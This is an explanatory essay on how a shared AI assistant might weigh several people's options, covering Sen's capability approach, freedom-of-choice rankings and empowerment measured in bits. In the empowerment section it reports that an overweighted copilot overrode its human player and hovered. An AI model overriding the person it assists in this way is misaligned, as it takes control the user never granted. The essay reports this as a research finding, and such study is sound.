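# Combining Several People's Options When an AI Assists a Household or Ward

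## Serving several people by widening their options

An AI assistant can try to work out what a person wants and supply it, or it can expand what the person is able to do and leave them to decide what they want. Researchers who prefer the second approach think in terms of an option set, meaning everything a person could actually do or bring about in a given situation, such as getting downstairs, cooking, phoning a friend or seeing a doctor today. The idea is fairly easy to state for one person, but it gets harder when the same assistant serves a family, or a ward full of patients and their nurses. An hour spent widening one person's options can't be spent on anyone else's, so someone, by default the designer, has to decide how much each person's options count.

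Shared assistants already exist. In September 2026, Google turned CC, until then a personal briefing tool, into an agent for households. According to Oberoi (2026), in *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern*, CC has its own Google account, up to six people can send it documents and emails, and it sees only what each of them chooses to share. It uses this material to write one daily brief for the whole family, keep a common calendar, fill in permission slips and draw up weekly meal plans, but it does not submit forms or make payments by itself. Writing for Google, Shane (2026) says in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* that the aim is to let households "spend less time on logistics". Family members must also share the week's time and the dinner table, which are scarcer than computing time. A family that eats together shares one meal plan, and a plan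 that suits a diabetic grandmother may leave a teenager with little to choose from.

An assistant's own time is scarce on a ward. Nurses spend about 15 percent of their working hours on logistics, according to *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* ("Robot colleague for the ward", 2026), a press release on the German science news service idw. The Berlin firm Pi4_robotics, the research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the Charité hospital are developing a robot to take over some of that work. They want it to check the stock of gloves, dressings and disinfectant in patients' rooms, refill it from the ward's store, and bring nurses whatever they need at short notice. In its free time, it is meant to inform and entertain patients. Task-planning software decides what the robot does when, so the software has to set priorities among the people the robot serves. Leaving entertainment for the robot's free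 time already puts bored patients last.

Google and the Berlin partners talk about saving time, not widening options. The allocation problem still arises for their machines, and it would also arise for an assistant built to widen options.

### Why aim at options and not at satisfaction

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give three reasons not to build a helpful machine around finding out what people want and getting them as much of it as possible. People's goals change. Observers cannot identify them from behaviour, because the same behaviour fits many different goals; a man who never leaves his room may like it there, or may be afraid of the stairs. And any prediction of what someone wants remains uncertain. In the assistance game, the best-known design for learning what people want, the machine starts out unsure of a person's utility function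 (a numerical score for how much the person values each outcome) and learns it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes there is a true utility function that the machine could in principle discover.

Heitzig and Potham's own proposal requires less knowledge of the person and more knowledge of the world. The machine needs a model of what people would do if they had a given goal, and a model of what would then happen, but it forms no belief about which goal they have. Heitzig and Potham call it a working hypothesis that such a machine can be useful as well as safe, and the question is still open.

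An older argument for options doesn't depend on minds being hard to read. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made it in the 1980s against two rival measures of how well a person's life is going. One is utility, understood as happiness or the fulfilment of desires. Sen thought this measure would mislead even an assistant that could read satisfaction perfectly, because people adapt to their circumstances. Schokkaert's *The capabilities approach* quotes his description of someone ill-fed, unsheltered and sick who still scores high on happiness, having learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Expensive tastes cause the opposite problem, because someone living comfortably can be miserable for want of luxuries. On a ward, an assistant that aimed for satisfaction would attend to the patient who complained about the coffee and overlook the one who had stopped hoping to walk to the window.

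The other alternative to widening people's options is to give everyone the same resources, such as twenty minutes each of the robot's time. Sen objects that people differ in their ability to turn goods into anything worth having. Schokkaert's examples are food, whose nutritional value depends on the body that eats it, and books, which do little for someone who was never taught to read. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), which applies Sen's ideas to AI assistance, uses the example of a two-storey house. The house is safe shelter for an adult with strong legs, but as that person ages and weakens, they can do less and less in it, even though the house hasn't changed.

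Philosophers who use Sen's capability approach call anything that helps or hinders this conversion a conversion factor. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, sort these factors into personal ones such as reading skills, social ones such as norms about what girls may do, and environmental ones such as climate. A bicycle greatly widens what its owner can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but hardly widens it in a desert.

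Sen put the thing to measure somewhere between goods and happiness. A functioning is something a person does or is: moving about, eating well, seeing friends. A capability is the set of combinations of functionings the person could achieve, which makes it an option set described in terms of functionings. Schokkaert gives Sen's formula, which for a single person comes to this:

Q = { f(c(x)) : x in X, f in F }

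Here x is a bundle of goods, and X is the set of all bundles within the person's reach. The function c turns goods into their useful characteristics, such as bread into calories, and is the same for everybody. The function f is one way this person could use those characteristics, and F is the set of all the ways open to them. Each pair of a bundle and a way of using it yields one combination of functionings, and the capability Q is the set of all these combinations. An assistant can enlarge Q by expanding X, for example by fetching something out of reach, or by expanding F, for example by teaching someone to manage the stairs with a stick.

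A comparison of two undernourished people is the standard illustration of why the whole set matters, and not only the combination a person ends up with. One is starving because she is poor, and the other is rich and fasts for religious reasons. Their nutrition is identical, but the fasting woman could eat, and a measure of achieved functionings alone would not show this.

### Comparing levels and comparing units

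None of this explains how to weigh one person's capability against another's. Economists have long been wary of making such comparisons of welfare. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics gave the best-known form of the objection, that no observation can settle whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. The problem is that many different scales fit the same choices. If Ben takes tea when he could have had coffee, an economist can assign 2 to tea and 1 to coffee, or 2,000 and 1, and both pairs fit his choice. Choices between gambles give more information. If Ben is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and water, then, on the standard theory, coffee lies exactly halfway between the other two. But multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten, or adding fifty to each, would still predict the same choices. Because his choices don't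 fix the zero or the unit of his scale, they can't show how it lines up with anyone else's.

An interpersonal comparison can be of levels or of units. A comparison of levels is a judgement that one person has more than another. A comparison of units is a judgement that one person's gain is larger than another's gain or loss. Suppose a nurse has a single dose of painkiller and two patients in pain. Which patient is suffering more is a question of levels, and whose pain the dose would relieve more is a question of units. The two answers may favour different patients.

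It can be possible to compare how well off people are without being able to compare their gains, and the reverse is also possible. If a ward grades everyone's pain as none, mild or severe, and the words mean the same for all, staff can tell who is worse off, but not whether going from severe to mild is a bigger relief than going from mild to none. If two people's scales share a unit but not a zero, their gains can be compared, but we can't tell which of them is better off. Much of the later theory depends on which of these comparisons a method may use. Arrow's theorem, for example, is about combining people's rankings when neither is allowed.

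Sen proposed capability as a better basis for comparing people. His question was "Equality of what?", and anyone who wants to equalise something has to compare people. In Schokkaert's account, one of Sen's complaints about utility inferred from choices was that it cannot easily support comparisons between people. The hope that an assistant could avoid these comparisons by looking at people's options goes beyond anything Sen claimed for capability.

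Switching to options may also leave comparisons between people difficult. *Securing Basic Well-being for All* (Gotoh and Yoshihara, 2013) divides society into groups by type of disadvantage and assumes that people can be compared within a group but not across groups. Gotoh and Yoshihara contrast this with the theory of the political philosopher John Rawls, which gives priority to the least advantaged and so assumes that levels of advantage can be compared throughout society. One of their examples is an atomic bomb survivor who has decided to live as a witness to the bombing. An air ticket to a congress in New York may count as a basic necessity for this person, and lacking it is difficult to compare with lacking a wheelchair ramp. On a ward, staff can probably say which of two patients with broken hips is less mobile. It is much less clear whether either has fewer options than a patient who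 walks well but cannot speak. Gotoh and Yoshihara rely on examples like these rather than measurements, so their boundary between groups is a modelling assumption. Still, anyone who wants to put every patient on one scale has to explain why patients with different types of disadvantage can be compared.

### Ada, Ben and Cleo

In a small example, Ada, Ben and Cleo share a home and one assistant. Ada can now attain 2 goals for sure, Ben 16 and Cleo 4. A goal is an outcome someone might want to bring about, whether or not they want it today, and "for sure" means that luck plays no part. The assistant has time for only one of three plans, each of which helps one person and leaves the other two's options unchanged. In this first version of the example, what each person can attain does not depend on what the others do.

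| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 goals (1 bit) | 16 goals (4 bits) | 4 goals (2 bits) |
| Plan A | 4 goals (2 bits) | 16 goals (4 bits) | 4 goals (2 bits) |
| Plan B | 2 goals (1 bit) | 64 goals (6 bits) | 4 goals (2 bits) |
| Plan C | 2 goals (1 bit) | 16 goals (4 bits) | 32 goals (5 bits) |

The figures in brackets are logarithms to base 2. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, so each doubling of k adds one bit. Heitzig and Potham measure individual power on this scale. The scale is also used in the older literature on empowerment to measure how much information a person's actions can carry into later states of the world.

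Choices in separate parts of life multiply, and the case for the logarithm is that it lets us add them instead. Someone who can pick any of 4 dinners and, independently, any of 8 ways to spend the afternoon has 32 possible days. Measured in bits, the two choices are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and the total for a life is the sum over its unconnected parts. Heitzig and Potham adopt this additivity as an axiom and prove that only the logarithmic form satisfies it and six other axioms. A year earlier, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) called the choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" because combining people's numbers would involve a further transformation anyway.

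The choice between counts and bits matters when comparing people. Plan B gives Ben 48 more goals and plan C gives Cleo 28 more, so Ben gains more in goals. In bits, Cleo gains more, with 3 to Ben's 2. Switching from counts to bits can therefore change comparisons of units (how much each person gains). It never changes comparisons of levels (how much each person has), because a logarithm preserves order. Ada, for example, has the fewest options on both scales.

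The counts are also somewhat suspect. London and Heidari object to utility functions for placing every aspect of a life on a single scale, as though anything could be traded for anything else. A count of goals does much the same, since reaching the bathroom without help adds one to Ada's total and so does choosing a television channel. A theorem supports plain counting, but it rests on axioms that Sen rejected.

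To choose among the plans, the assistant needs an aggregation rule, which turns everyone's numbers or rankings into one ranking of the plans. Before choosing a rule, the designers have to decide whether Ada's numbers and Ben's belong on the same scale. Comparability across people was one of the properties Heitzig and Potham wanted in their 2025 paper, and they achieved it by treating every goal as an event that either happens or does not. Everyone's ability to attain a goal is then a probability between 0 and 1. This rules out the "utility monster", a person whose boundless capacity for satisfaction would outweigh everyone else's interests. But it also makes a goal that Ada is certain to attain count exactly as much as one that Ben is certain to attain. That equal weighting is the designers' choice, and no observation of Ada and Ben shows that it is right.

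The central question is whether switching from welfare to options removes the need to compare people or only moves the comparison elsewhere. It removes the need only if the assistant can choose among plans A, B and C without judging at any step that Ada has less than Ben, or that Cleo would gain more than he would. If the list of goals, the logarithm or the aggregation rule depends on such a judgement, the comparison has only moved, and it is fair to ask whether it is any easier to defend there.

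## Ranking one person's option sets

Plan A takes Ada from 2 goals to 4, but whether it widens her options depends on which 4 they are. Suppose she can currently reach the bathroom and the balcony. If the plan adds the kitchen and the garden, she loses nothing, and we can call this an improvement without knowing her tastes. If the assistant moves her bed downstairs instead, she may gain the kitchen, the garden and the front door, keep a bathroom, and lose the balcony where she used to sit. She still has 4 goals, but somebody has to judge whether the new set is better than the old one. This problem comes up before anyone compares Ada with Ben.

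Set inclusion ranks one option set above another if the first contains everything in the second and at least one more option. Hardly anyone disputes that an extra option leaves a person at least as free as before, as long as she does the choosing herself. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a mortal enemy choosing for her, in which case extra options can only hurt her. Ward staff are not hostile to patients, but they often choose for them, so it is worth checking whether the patient makes the choice.

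Set inclusion cannot rank the option sets in the second case, and most cases are like the second. Ten possible options make 1,023 different option sets, and inclusion can order only about 11 percent of the pairs. An assistant whose plans each add some options and remove others could rarely use inclusion to rank them.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed how little it takes to get from there to a ranking of every pair. They proposed three axioms, or conditions that a ranking by freedom of choice should meet:

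1. Indifference between no-choice situations. Any two sets with a single option in them offer the same freedom. If Ada can have only soup, she is exactly as free as if she could have only salad.
2. Strict monotonicity. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Independence. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other, and neither does removing an option from both.

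If the ranking must also be transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), the only one that satisfies all three axioms ranks option sets by the number of options in them.

The first step of the proof can be illustrated with a lunch menu, by showing that {soup, salad} ties with {omelette, pasta}. By the first axiom, {soup} ties with {omelette}. Independence preserves the tie when salad is added to both, so {soup, salad} ties with {omelette, salad}. The first axiom also implies that {salad} ties with {pasta}, and adding omelette to both shows that {omelette, salad} ties with {omelette, pasta}. By transitivity, {soup, salad} ties with {omelette, pasta}. Swapping one option at a time works for larger sets too, so any two sets of the same size tie.

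The second step is to show that an extra option always adds freedom. By strict monotonicity, {soup, salad} ranks above {soup}. Adding omelette to both sets preserves this ranking, so {soup, salad, omelette} ranks above {soup, omelette}. We can repeat this with any remaining dishes.

Under these axioms, any set of five options ranks above any set of three. Any three of the five tie with the set of three because the sizes match, and the full five rank above those three because they include two more options. The axioms imply that every pair of sets can be ranked, so this doesn't have to be assumed separately.

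Foster weakens the axioms one by one to see which one leads to counting. If adding a second option only has to leave Ada with at least as much freedom, just one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. If independence is then limited to adding options, not removing them, the possible rankings are those that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. For instance, three options might beat two, while a fourth adds nothing. These rankings are all still forms of counting, so Foster concludes that the first axiom is the key one, because treating all single options as equal leaves little besides the number of options to base a ranking on.

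### Why its discoverers called it naive

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they thought of their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, showing that at least one of the axioms must be rejected. In their example, a person who can travel only by train is as free, by the first axiom, as one who can travel only in a blue car. If each can also use a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free. But the first can now choose between rail and road, while the second can choose only the colour of the car. Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence, because it ignores how much a new option resembles the existing ones.

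Sen blamed the first axiom. In one of his examples, which Foster retells, counting ranks a set of "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" options equal to a set of "bad", "awful" and "dismal" ones. Sen also thought it absurd to say that someone who may only hop home on one leg is as free as someone who may only walk home normally. This objection is serious for an assistant, because an assistant that maximised the number of options could score very well by offering Ada thirty that would all make her miserable.

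Still, counting is close to what many people mean by freedom of choice. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries which of two health insurance plans gave more freedom of choice and which was better overall. Each plan covered one to three hospitals, with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. The researchers matched each person's fifteen answers to the closest of 23 ranking rules. For the freedom question, 68 percent of people fitted a rule based mainly on the number of hospitals, and 38 percent fitted plain counting. When the longer list added a hospital almost identical to the two already there, 73 percent said it offered more freedom, compared with 75 percent when the added hospital was clearly different.

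Only 16 percent of respondents fitted a size-based rule when judging which plan was better overall. One question added a very bad hospital to a list of two good ones. Over half of the respondents said the longer list gave more freedom, but only 25 percent thought it was the better plan, while 28 percent preferred the shorter one. They were judging very short lists on behalf of strangers, which is quite different from judging everything a person can do in a day. But the gap between the two sets of answers is large, and it fits van Hees and Marcel Wissenburg's argument in *Freedom and Opportunity* (1999) that the amount of freedom in a set is separate from the set's value, and that disagreements among rankings that use preferences are really about value. A designer who wants to widen Ada's options presumably cares about both freedom and value.

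### Counting variety instead

One way to handle near-duplicates is to measure how varied the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the ranges of option sets. Each option is a point in a space whose dimensions are its characteristics. A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose an area called the convex hull, and the larger this area, the more freedom the set offers. Two cars that differ only in colour are close together and enclose almost nothing.

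Van Hees objects that this ignores everything in the middle. Suppose the options are political opinions a person may express, arranged from left to right. A regime that permits only the two extremes offers the same range as one that also permits many positions between them, so the two regimes would offer equal freedom of speech. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted this consequence, arguing that the extremes matter most for free speech. Van Hees replies that many Western countries, which forbid only extreme right-wing opinions, would then have less freedom of speech than a country that allowed only the two extremes.

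In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a different fix, which was to sort options into groups of similar ones and count the groups. The red and blue cars then count as one option, but the method treats all differences between groups as equal. In van Hees's example, a blue train and a red bus would offer exactly as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

Van Hees found a contradiction in the obvious next step, which is to use degrees of difference. Suppose Ada can go out for one, two, three or four hours, and we measure how much a new outing differs from a set by its distance from the nearest outing already in the set. A milder axiom replaces independence. If two sets tie and a new option is added to both, the set it differs from more ranks higher. If one set is already ahead, it stays ahead as long as the new option differs from it at least as much as from the other.

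The sets {1} and {4} tie because neither offers a choice. Suppose the three-hour outing is added to both. It is two hours away from 1 but only one hour away from 4, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}. The two-hour outing is then added to both. It is one hour from the nearest outing in either set, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. Adding the same outings in the opposite order gives the opposite result. Adding 2 first makes {2, 4} beat {1, 2}, and then adding 3 makes {2, 3, 4} beat {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first ranking. Measuring distance from the farthest outing also leads to a contradiction. Van Hees points to theories of diversity that avoid the problem by starting from different assumptions, but an assistant would still need the distances, such as whether tea with a friend is closer to a phone call with her or to tea alone.

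### Options somebody might want

Sen's objection needs a different solution, because three dreadful options can still differ greatly from one another. Economists usually rank a set by its best option according to the person's own preferences. This handles both the dismal set and the duplicate cars, but it ranks a set containing only Ada's favourite equal to one containing her favourite and everything else. An assistant using this ranking would have no reason to keep any option open for her except the one it expected her to pick. It would also have to know which option that was, and one of the main advantages of working with options was that the assistant didn't need to know this.

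A compromise is to count only the options that a reasonable person in Ada's position might rank first. Soup and salad both count, since reasonable people differ about lunch, but hopping home doesn't, since no reasonable person in her position would rank it first. Pattanaik and Xu adopted a version of this approach in 1998.

This idea conflicts with the first axiom of the counting theorem, as Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already shown in 1982. If every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, then giving the option of walking to a person who can only hop increases her freedom, but giving the option of hopping to a person who can only walk adds nothing. So {walk, hop} ranks above {hop} but equal to {walk}. This means {walk} ranks above {hop}, although the axiom requires them to be equal.

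In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option essential to a set if removing it would reduce the person's freedom. On one natural reading, an option is essential if some reasonable preference would rank it first in the set. To compare two sets, they pool all the options, find the essential ones in the pool, and rank higher whichever set contains more of them. This amounts to counting options if every option is always essential, and to ranking sets by their best option if each set has only one essential option.

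This ranking can be circular. Puppe and Xu prove this with an abstract example, which can be restated using meals and outings. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a home-cooked dinner to any of three microwave meals, and opinions differ about everything else. The three microwave meals beat a concert and a walk, by three essential options to two. The concert and the walk beat the home-cooked dinner, by two to one. But the dinner beats the three microwave meals, because none of them is essential when the dinner is also available. An assistant choosing among these three sets would find that each loses to another. Puppe and Xu show that their ranking avoids such inconsistencies only under very restrictive conditions, and they conclude that it probably needs more information than which options are essential.

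### Foster's effective freedom

In *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), first written in the early 1990s, Foster compares option sets by agreement among preference orderings instead of by a count. Ada has a collection of possible orderings, each ranking all the options from best to worst, and she doesn't yet know which one she will have when she chooses. Set A offers at least as much effective freedom as set B if, under every ordering in the collection, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. The best option in A may differ from one ordering to the next.

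This never runs in a circle, but it leaves pairs unranked when the orderings disagree. Foster fills the gaps with an index. Let X be the set of all the options under consideration. The index counts the options that A effectively covers:

D(A) = { y in X : under every possible ordering, some x in A is at least as good as y }

A's score is the number of options in D(A). The score agrees with effective freedom on every pair of option sets that effective freedom ranks, and it also ranks the remaining pairs.

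Two of the earlier rankings are special cases. If the assistant knows exactly what Ada wants, the collection contains a single ordering. D(A) then consists of everything no better than A's best option, so the set with the better best option scores higher, as in the best-option ranking. If the assistant knows nothing about what Ada might want, the collection contains every logically possible ordering. Any option outside A then comes first in some ordering, so A covers only its own members. Effective freedom therefore reduces to set inclusion, and the index becomes Pattanaik and Xu's count.

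An example shows how much these measures can differ. Ada has five ways to spend an afternoon: a party, a café with two friends, chess with a neighbour, a phone call, or time alone in the garden. She ranks them in that order on sociable days and in reverse on quiet days. Set P is {party, garden}, set Q is {café, chess, phone call}, and set R is {party, café, garden}.

| Comparison | Set inclusion | Counting | Effective freedom |
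|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | no ranking | Q is better (3 to 2) | P is better |
| P and R | R is better | R is better (3 to 2) | tie |
| Q and R | no ranking | tie (3 to 3) | R is better |

Effective freedom ranks P above Q, even though Q is larger, because P contains Ada's favourite for either mood. Adding the café to P makes no difference, because she would never go there if she could have the party or the garden. On Foster's index, P and R each cover all five afternoons and Q covers three.

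But suppose Ada sometimes wakes up wanting chess most, then the café, the phone call, the party and the garden. With this third ordering added, effective freedom leaves P and Q unranked. On the index, P drops from five to two while Q stays at three, so Q now ranks higher. These results changed even though Ada's options did not, so whoever writes the list of possible preferences has a lot of influence over which set comes out ahead.

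Foster's definition assumes that Ada knows her mood before she chooses. If she must book a taxi the day before, P is less attractive, because she may wake up in the wrong mood for the outing she booked. For such cases Sen proposed a stricter test, under which a set ranks ahead of another only if it contains a single option that is at least as good as everything in the other set under every ordering. With Ada's original two moods, neither P nor Q passes. She might sensibly book the chess, which is neither her favourite nor her least favourite outing in either mood.

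### Wanting both freedom and good options

In the hospital survey, more than 80 percent of people at least once preferred a plan they had said gave more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. Many people therefore seem to care about the choice itself as well as what they get from it. Sen had suggested treating freedom as one criterion and supplementing it with preferences.

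In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, the economist Nicolas Gravel showed that the combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences already include the freedom ranking, which means that she never prefers a set that offers less freedom. In that case, freedom matters only because she prefers it. Without this condition, Gravel can guarantee that "better than" is transitive, but not that "as good as" is.

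An assistant that treats moves between tied option sets as harmless can leave a person worse off. Suppose it ranks one set above another if the set is ahead on the number of options or the quality of its best option, and not behind on the other criterion. If each set is ahead on one criterion, they tie. Ada's first set has two options, the better of which is excellent; the second has three, the best of which is poor; and the third has only one, which is fair. The first set ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third on both criteria. The assistant could move Ada from the first set to the second and then to the third, leaving her worse off by its own rule.

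Foster describes two ways around this. An assistant could leave the conflicts unranked instead of calling them ties. With five options in a strict order of preference, this leaves about 10 percent of pairs unranked, compared with 61 percent under inclusion. Or it could fix an exchange rate and average the two scores. Foster takes a set with three options whose best scores 7 for quality, and another with four options whose best scores 5. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first set wins. Adding the same option, with a score of 8, to both sets changes the averages to 6 and 6.5, so the second set wins. It is hard to see why the same addition to both sets should reverse their order.

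### Preferences that shrink to fit

Another difficulty with ranking options by a person's actual preferences is that preferences adapt to circumstances, which is why some people turned to options in the first place. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans every university that teaches medicine. By his original preferences, Bob has clearly lost freedom. But he adapts and comes to prefer farming, and if we apply Puppe and Xu's ranking to his new preferences, he is as free as he was before the ban. By the same ranking, the patient who has stopped hoping to walk to the window would lose no freedom if the assistant stopped helping her to walk.

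Using reasonable preferences was supposed to prevent this, since a preference formed by giving up arguably isn't reasonable. Costella reviews attempts to define "reasonable" and finds no agreement on any definition that appeals to an outside standard. One alternative is to derive a person's reasonable preferences from her own deeper values. But then she must know how the options rank under each of her values, and someone else must be able to find this out.

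Costella's own answer is to use the person's actual preferences in a different way. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she argues that people express what they care about by choosing, which they can do only if there are other options they could have turned down. An option Bob wouldn't take can therefore still be valuable to him, as long as it differs meaningfully from the ones he has. She argues that his preferences are enough to identify such options without a theory of reasonableness. This approach is attractive for career choices, but it is less obvious how much self-expression is involved in reaching the bathroom unaided, which Ada probably wants to do for other reasons.

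Foster's scheme offers partial protection, provided somebody remembers to include in the collection the ordering that the patient had before she gave up. Losing the walk to the window can then still lower her effective freedom.

### What the assistant has to know about Ada

Set inclusion requires only a list of what Ada can do. Counting also requires deciding what is a separate option, and nothing about Ada settles whether a red car and a blue car are one option or two. Measures of variety instead require many smaller decisions about how different the options are from one another. None of the three methods uses her preferences, which protects her from a wrong guess about them but also means that a terrible option can count as much as a wonderful one.

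The best-option ranking requires knowing Ada's actual preferences at the moment of choice. Rankings by reasonable preferences require less knowledge of Ada herself, but they require a judgement about which preferences are reasonable for someone in her position. Effective freedom requires the orderings she might have but not how likely each one is, as in Heitzig and Potham's approach to goals. Kenneth Arrow wanted every pair of sets to have a ranking, so he averaged the value of Ada's best option over all her possible preferences. This requires a probability for each preference and the value of each option to her under it, which is a lot to know about someone who may not have decided what to do.

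All of these measures also assume that the list of options is already known. Researchers who study capability usually have to use questionnaires to get it, and measures in bits also require knowing how reliably Ada can bring about each outcome. In a shared home, even a complete and accurate list may not stay accurate for long, since Ada can play chess with the neighbour only if Ben hasn't already invited him to the pub.

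## Empowerment: control over outcomes measured in bits

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much information a person's actions can carry into later states of the world. Suppose Ada has a bedside controller with four buttons, for the lamp, the radio, the blinds and the heater. If faulty wiring makes the lamp button sometimes turn on the radio, four results are still possible, so a count of her options stays at four, but her empowerment falls because the buttons are less reliable.

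In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as a general-purpose motive for animals and robots, to replace goals that a designer has to write for each task. They noticed that a bacterium with more sugar, a chimpanzee with more status and a person with more money all have more options, and they wanted one quantity that covered all three cases.

### Four buttons

Imagine that a visitor looks into Ada's room after she has pressed one button, and tries to work out which one it was. The amount the visitor learns on average is called the mutual information between the action A and the resulting state S:

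I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the visitor's uncertainty about the state of the room before knowing which button Ada pressed, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once she tells them. Both are in bits, and k equally likely states make log₂ k bits of uncertainty. The result depends on how often Ada presses each button, so Klyubin and colleagues take the largest value that any pattern of pressing could give:

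Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions for A

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel can reliably carry. Here the channel's input is Ada's actions, and its output is what she perceives afterwards.

If the buttons work, the best pattern is to press all four equally often. The visitor starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which device will respond and has none left after hearing which button Ada pressed, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the wires are crossed, each button is equally likely to do its own job or the next one's. The lamp button turns on the lamp or the radio, the radio button works the radio or the blinds, and so on, with the heater button turning on the heater or the lamp. A visitor who knows which button Ada pressed now still has 1 bit of uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

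Ada could get the same 1 bit by using only the lamp and blinds buttons, because their results never overlap. Measured in bits, the faulty controller is as good as one with two reliable buttons, but it is much worse if she wants the lamp, since no button gives her more than an even chance of getting it.

For longer periods, the action becomes a sequence of n steps, usually fixed in advance, and the state is what the person perceives at the end. Effects the person never perceives don't count. A neurosurgeon might see that the person can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to empowerment if the person never notices the result.

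When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate this with an agent that can make five moves in a maze of 100 squares. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on where it starts, which corresponds to 11 to about 46 reachable squares.

### What Ada could do and what she actually does

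Taking the maximum assumes that Ada presses the buttons in whatever pattern carries the most information, but people don't choose buttons for that reason. Suppose all four buttons work, and she chooses the lamp half the time, the radio a quarter of the time, and the blinds and the heater an eighth of the time each. The mutual information is then 1.75 bits instead of the maximum of 2, and it falls to zero if she only ever chooses the lamp.

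In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) call the version based on actual behaviour effective empowerment. They add it up over time, giving less weight to later moments. They prefer this version because an assistant can collect data on how people behave, but not on how they would behave if they were trying to exert as much influence as possible.

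Effective empowerment can't be used to distinguish a settled preference from a lack of choice. At mealtimes it is zero both for a rich woman who is fasting and for a poor woman who is starving, because neither of them eats.

Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. Under certain conditions, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so high effective empowerment guarantees some minimum average reward. The conditions are that the person chooses roughly sensibly, that every state is reachable, that the assistant looks far enough ahead, and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Because the average is taken over everything the person might want, the result doesn't guarantee that they will get the particular thing they want now.

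### Assistants that empower one person

The idea reached real users in 2020 with *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues), which begins with an example of a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer the goal wrongly guesses B and opens that instead. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

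The first experiment simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks on a grid and a robot that could move the blocks. When the person was boxed in at the centre, a robot with a list of two possible goals, including the true one, always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55 percent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 percent when the robot treated every square as a possible goal. The robot sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then stood waiting beside it, giving the robot no further clues. The empowering robot succeeded every time, though the person took 4.8 steps.

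Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot helped them but couldn't see where the site was. Computing empowerment was too slow for live play, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each position and used the variance of the final positions as a substitute. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with a copilot trained this way and 17 percent of the time with one trained without the bonus. The copilot helped mainly by slowing and steadying the craft.

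Variance is a rough substitute for empowerment because, much like range, it can fail to reflect how many options there are. Two extreme positions have a higher variance than five positions spread evenly between the same extremes. The study also found a problem with empowerment itself. When Du and colleagues gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because the craft could still go anywhere while hovering but not after landing. Myers and colleagues raise the same concern about families. Having a child greatly limits where a couple can go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one for that reason.

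Myers and colleagues replaced the simulated flights with a neural network that learns which later states tend to follow which actions. They tested their assistant without human participants in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, pairing it with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the assistant scored 91 points, compared with 69 for one that moved at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full.

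*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies empowerment to a language-model assistant that suggests the next piece of a program while someone is writing it. The mutual information between a person's next word and the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that word. Predictable text therefore gives the writer little influence, and the assistant may as well write it. To find such text, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how likely each actual continuation was. They kept the longest stretch whose overall probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that much and stop. The programs were attempts by another language model, Gemma 3, at 4,138 competition problems. The conference's plain-language summary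 of the paper describes the result as an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves people the interesting work.

Eighteen people worked on a programming problem, spending 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 with an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
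| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
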